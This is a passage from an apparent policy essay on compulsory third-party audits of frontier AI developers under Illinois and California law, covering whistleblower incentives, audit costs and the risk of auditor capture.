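The audit is also limited in scope. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assess its internal controls, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. A developer could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework. However, the same rules forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a determined auditor would have grounds to examine the evidence behind a developer's safety claims.

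Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. State officials can request the report, but their copy can have redactions too. The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation (0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold) and $3 million for later ones.

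California has started by regulating auditors. Two laws signed in September 2026 set criteria for official verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can carry out audits that state law requires, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. An unpaid researcher who checks a benchmark would apparently not need to register, since no state law requires that work. Virginia is studying a licensing system, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, whose staff advised on the Illinois and California laws.

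### Paying people who already know

An employee may know about a flaw that an outside evaluator would take months to find, or never find. In the participation condition, that employee has a high $f$ and a very low search cost $c$. The obstacle is $L$, the legal and career consequences of speaking up.

American law sometimes pays people to report wrongdoing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024, it had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

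Some evidence suggests that these payments work. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government is a major customer and False Claims Act awards are often available, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though some of it may be due to other differences between health care and other industries.

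Awards also attract weak reports. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An agency that offers awards for AI flaws would need a budget for triage, as the curl project did.

The Illinois Act protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. If staff who work on the risk of serious incidents report a substantial danger or a violation, the developer can't punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. California goes further by letting staff sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These protections reduce $L$, but they can't make other employers want to hire someone who has reported a former employer.

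Copying the SEC's formula would give employees in Illinois little incentive to report. Suppose an employee thinks reporting carries a 40% chance of losing $800,000 in future earnings, an expected cost of $320,000. If the chance of an award is 20%, the award would have to exceed $1.6 million to offset that. But 30% of the largest possible Illinois penalty is $900,000, and reporting a first violation would earn nothing, since the maximum penalty of $1 million doesn't exceed the SEC's threshold. Illinois would need higher penalties or a separate award fund.

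Some AI staff may already qualify for federal whistleblower awards. Someone who could prove that a developer misled investors about a test result might have a case to bring to the SEC, and a false safety claim in a government contract might fall under the False Claims Act. Neither route would help someone who knew only that a benchmark was broken, so an ordinary bounty open to employees of other companies would be more useful in that case.

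### The case against compulsory audits

The cost of audits weighs most on small companies. Illinois avoids much of this problem by covering only developers above a revenue threshold, so a $2 million audit would take at most 0.4% of a covered developer's revenue. Different rules in every state would add to the expense, which is partly why the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws. Illinois partly addresses this by letting developers follow federal rules instead, if Congress passes any that the state accepts as equivalent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has a section on independent verification.

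A more serious worry is that audits will become mere paperwork. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than the public. After an accident, a developer could point to a clean audit even if the auditor had checked only the developer's procedures. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a checklist written into law could soon be outdated.

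Supporters can reply that paperwork has some value. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. An auditor who arrives a year after a release can't easily tell what the developer knew unless somebody wrote it down. A yearly audit gives companies a reason to keep such records, and later investigators could use them even if the audit itself was superficial. That would justify a modest audit requirement, but not telling the public that an audited model is safe.

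Capture is the hardest objection to answer. Auditors may come to depend on developers, and large developers may shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI supported both California laws, perhaps because it sincerely wants oversight, or perhaps because a large company can meet requirements more easily than a small rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and limits on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit. These are sensible, but Gujarat also had formal safeguards, and auditors there still misreported 29% of readings. Rules about conduct are unlikely to be enough if developers can still choose who examines them.

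Reputation might protect AI audits better than it protected those in Gujarat. The market has only a few well-known evaluators, and one that missed an obvious danger could lose its standing everywhere. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in such markets have stronger reasons to be careful, but add that recent American history shows reputation isn't a reliable safeguard without oversight.

Illinois already has part of a better system, because from 2027 each large developer must pay its share of the state's cost of administering the Act. With an amendment, the state could collect the cost of the audits in the same way, draw auditors from an approved list and repeat some of their checks. The responsible agency can recommend changes in its first yearly report, due by 1 January 2029. By then it will have at most one round of audits to judge, and without re-checks it will have little way of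 knowing which were accurate.
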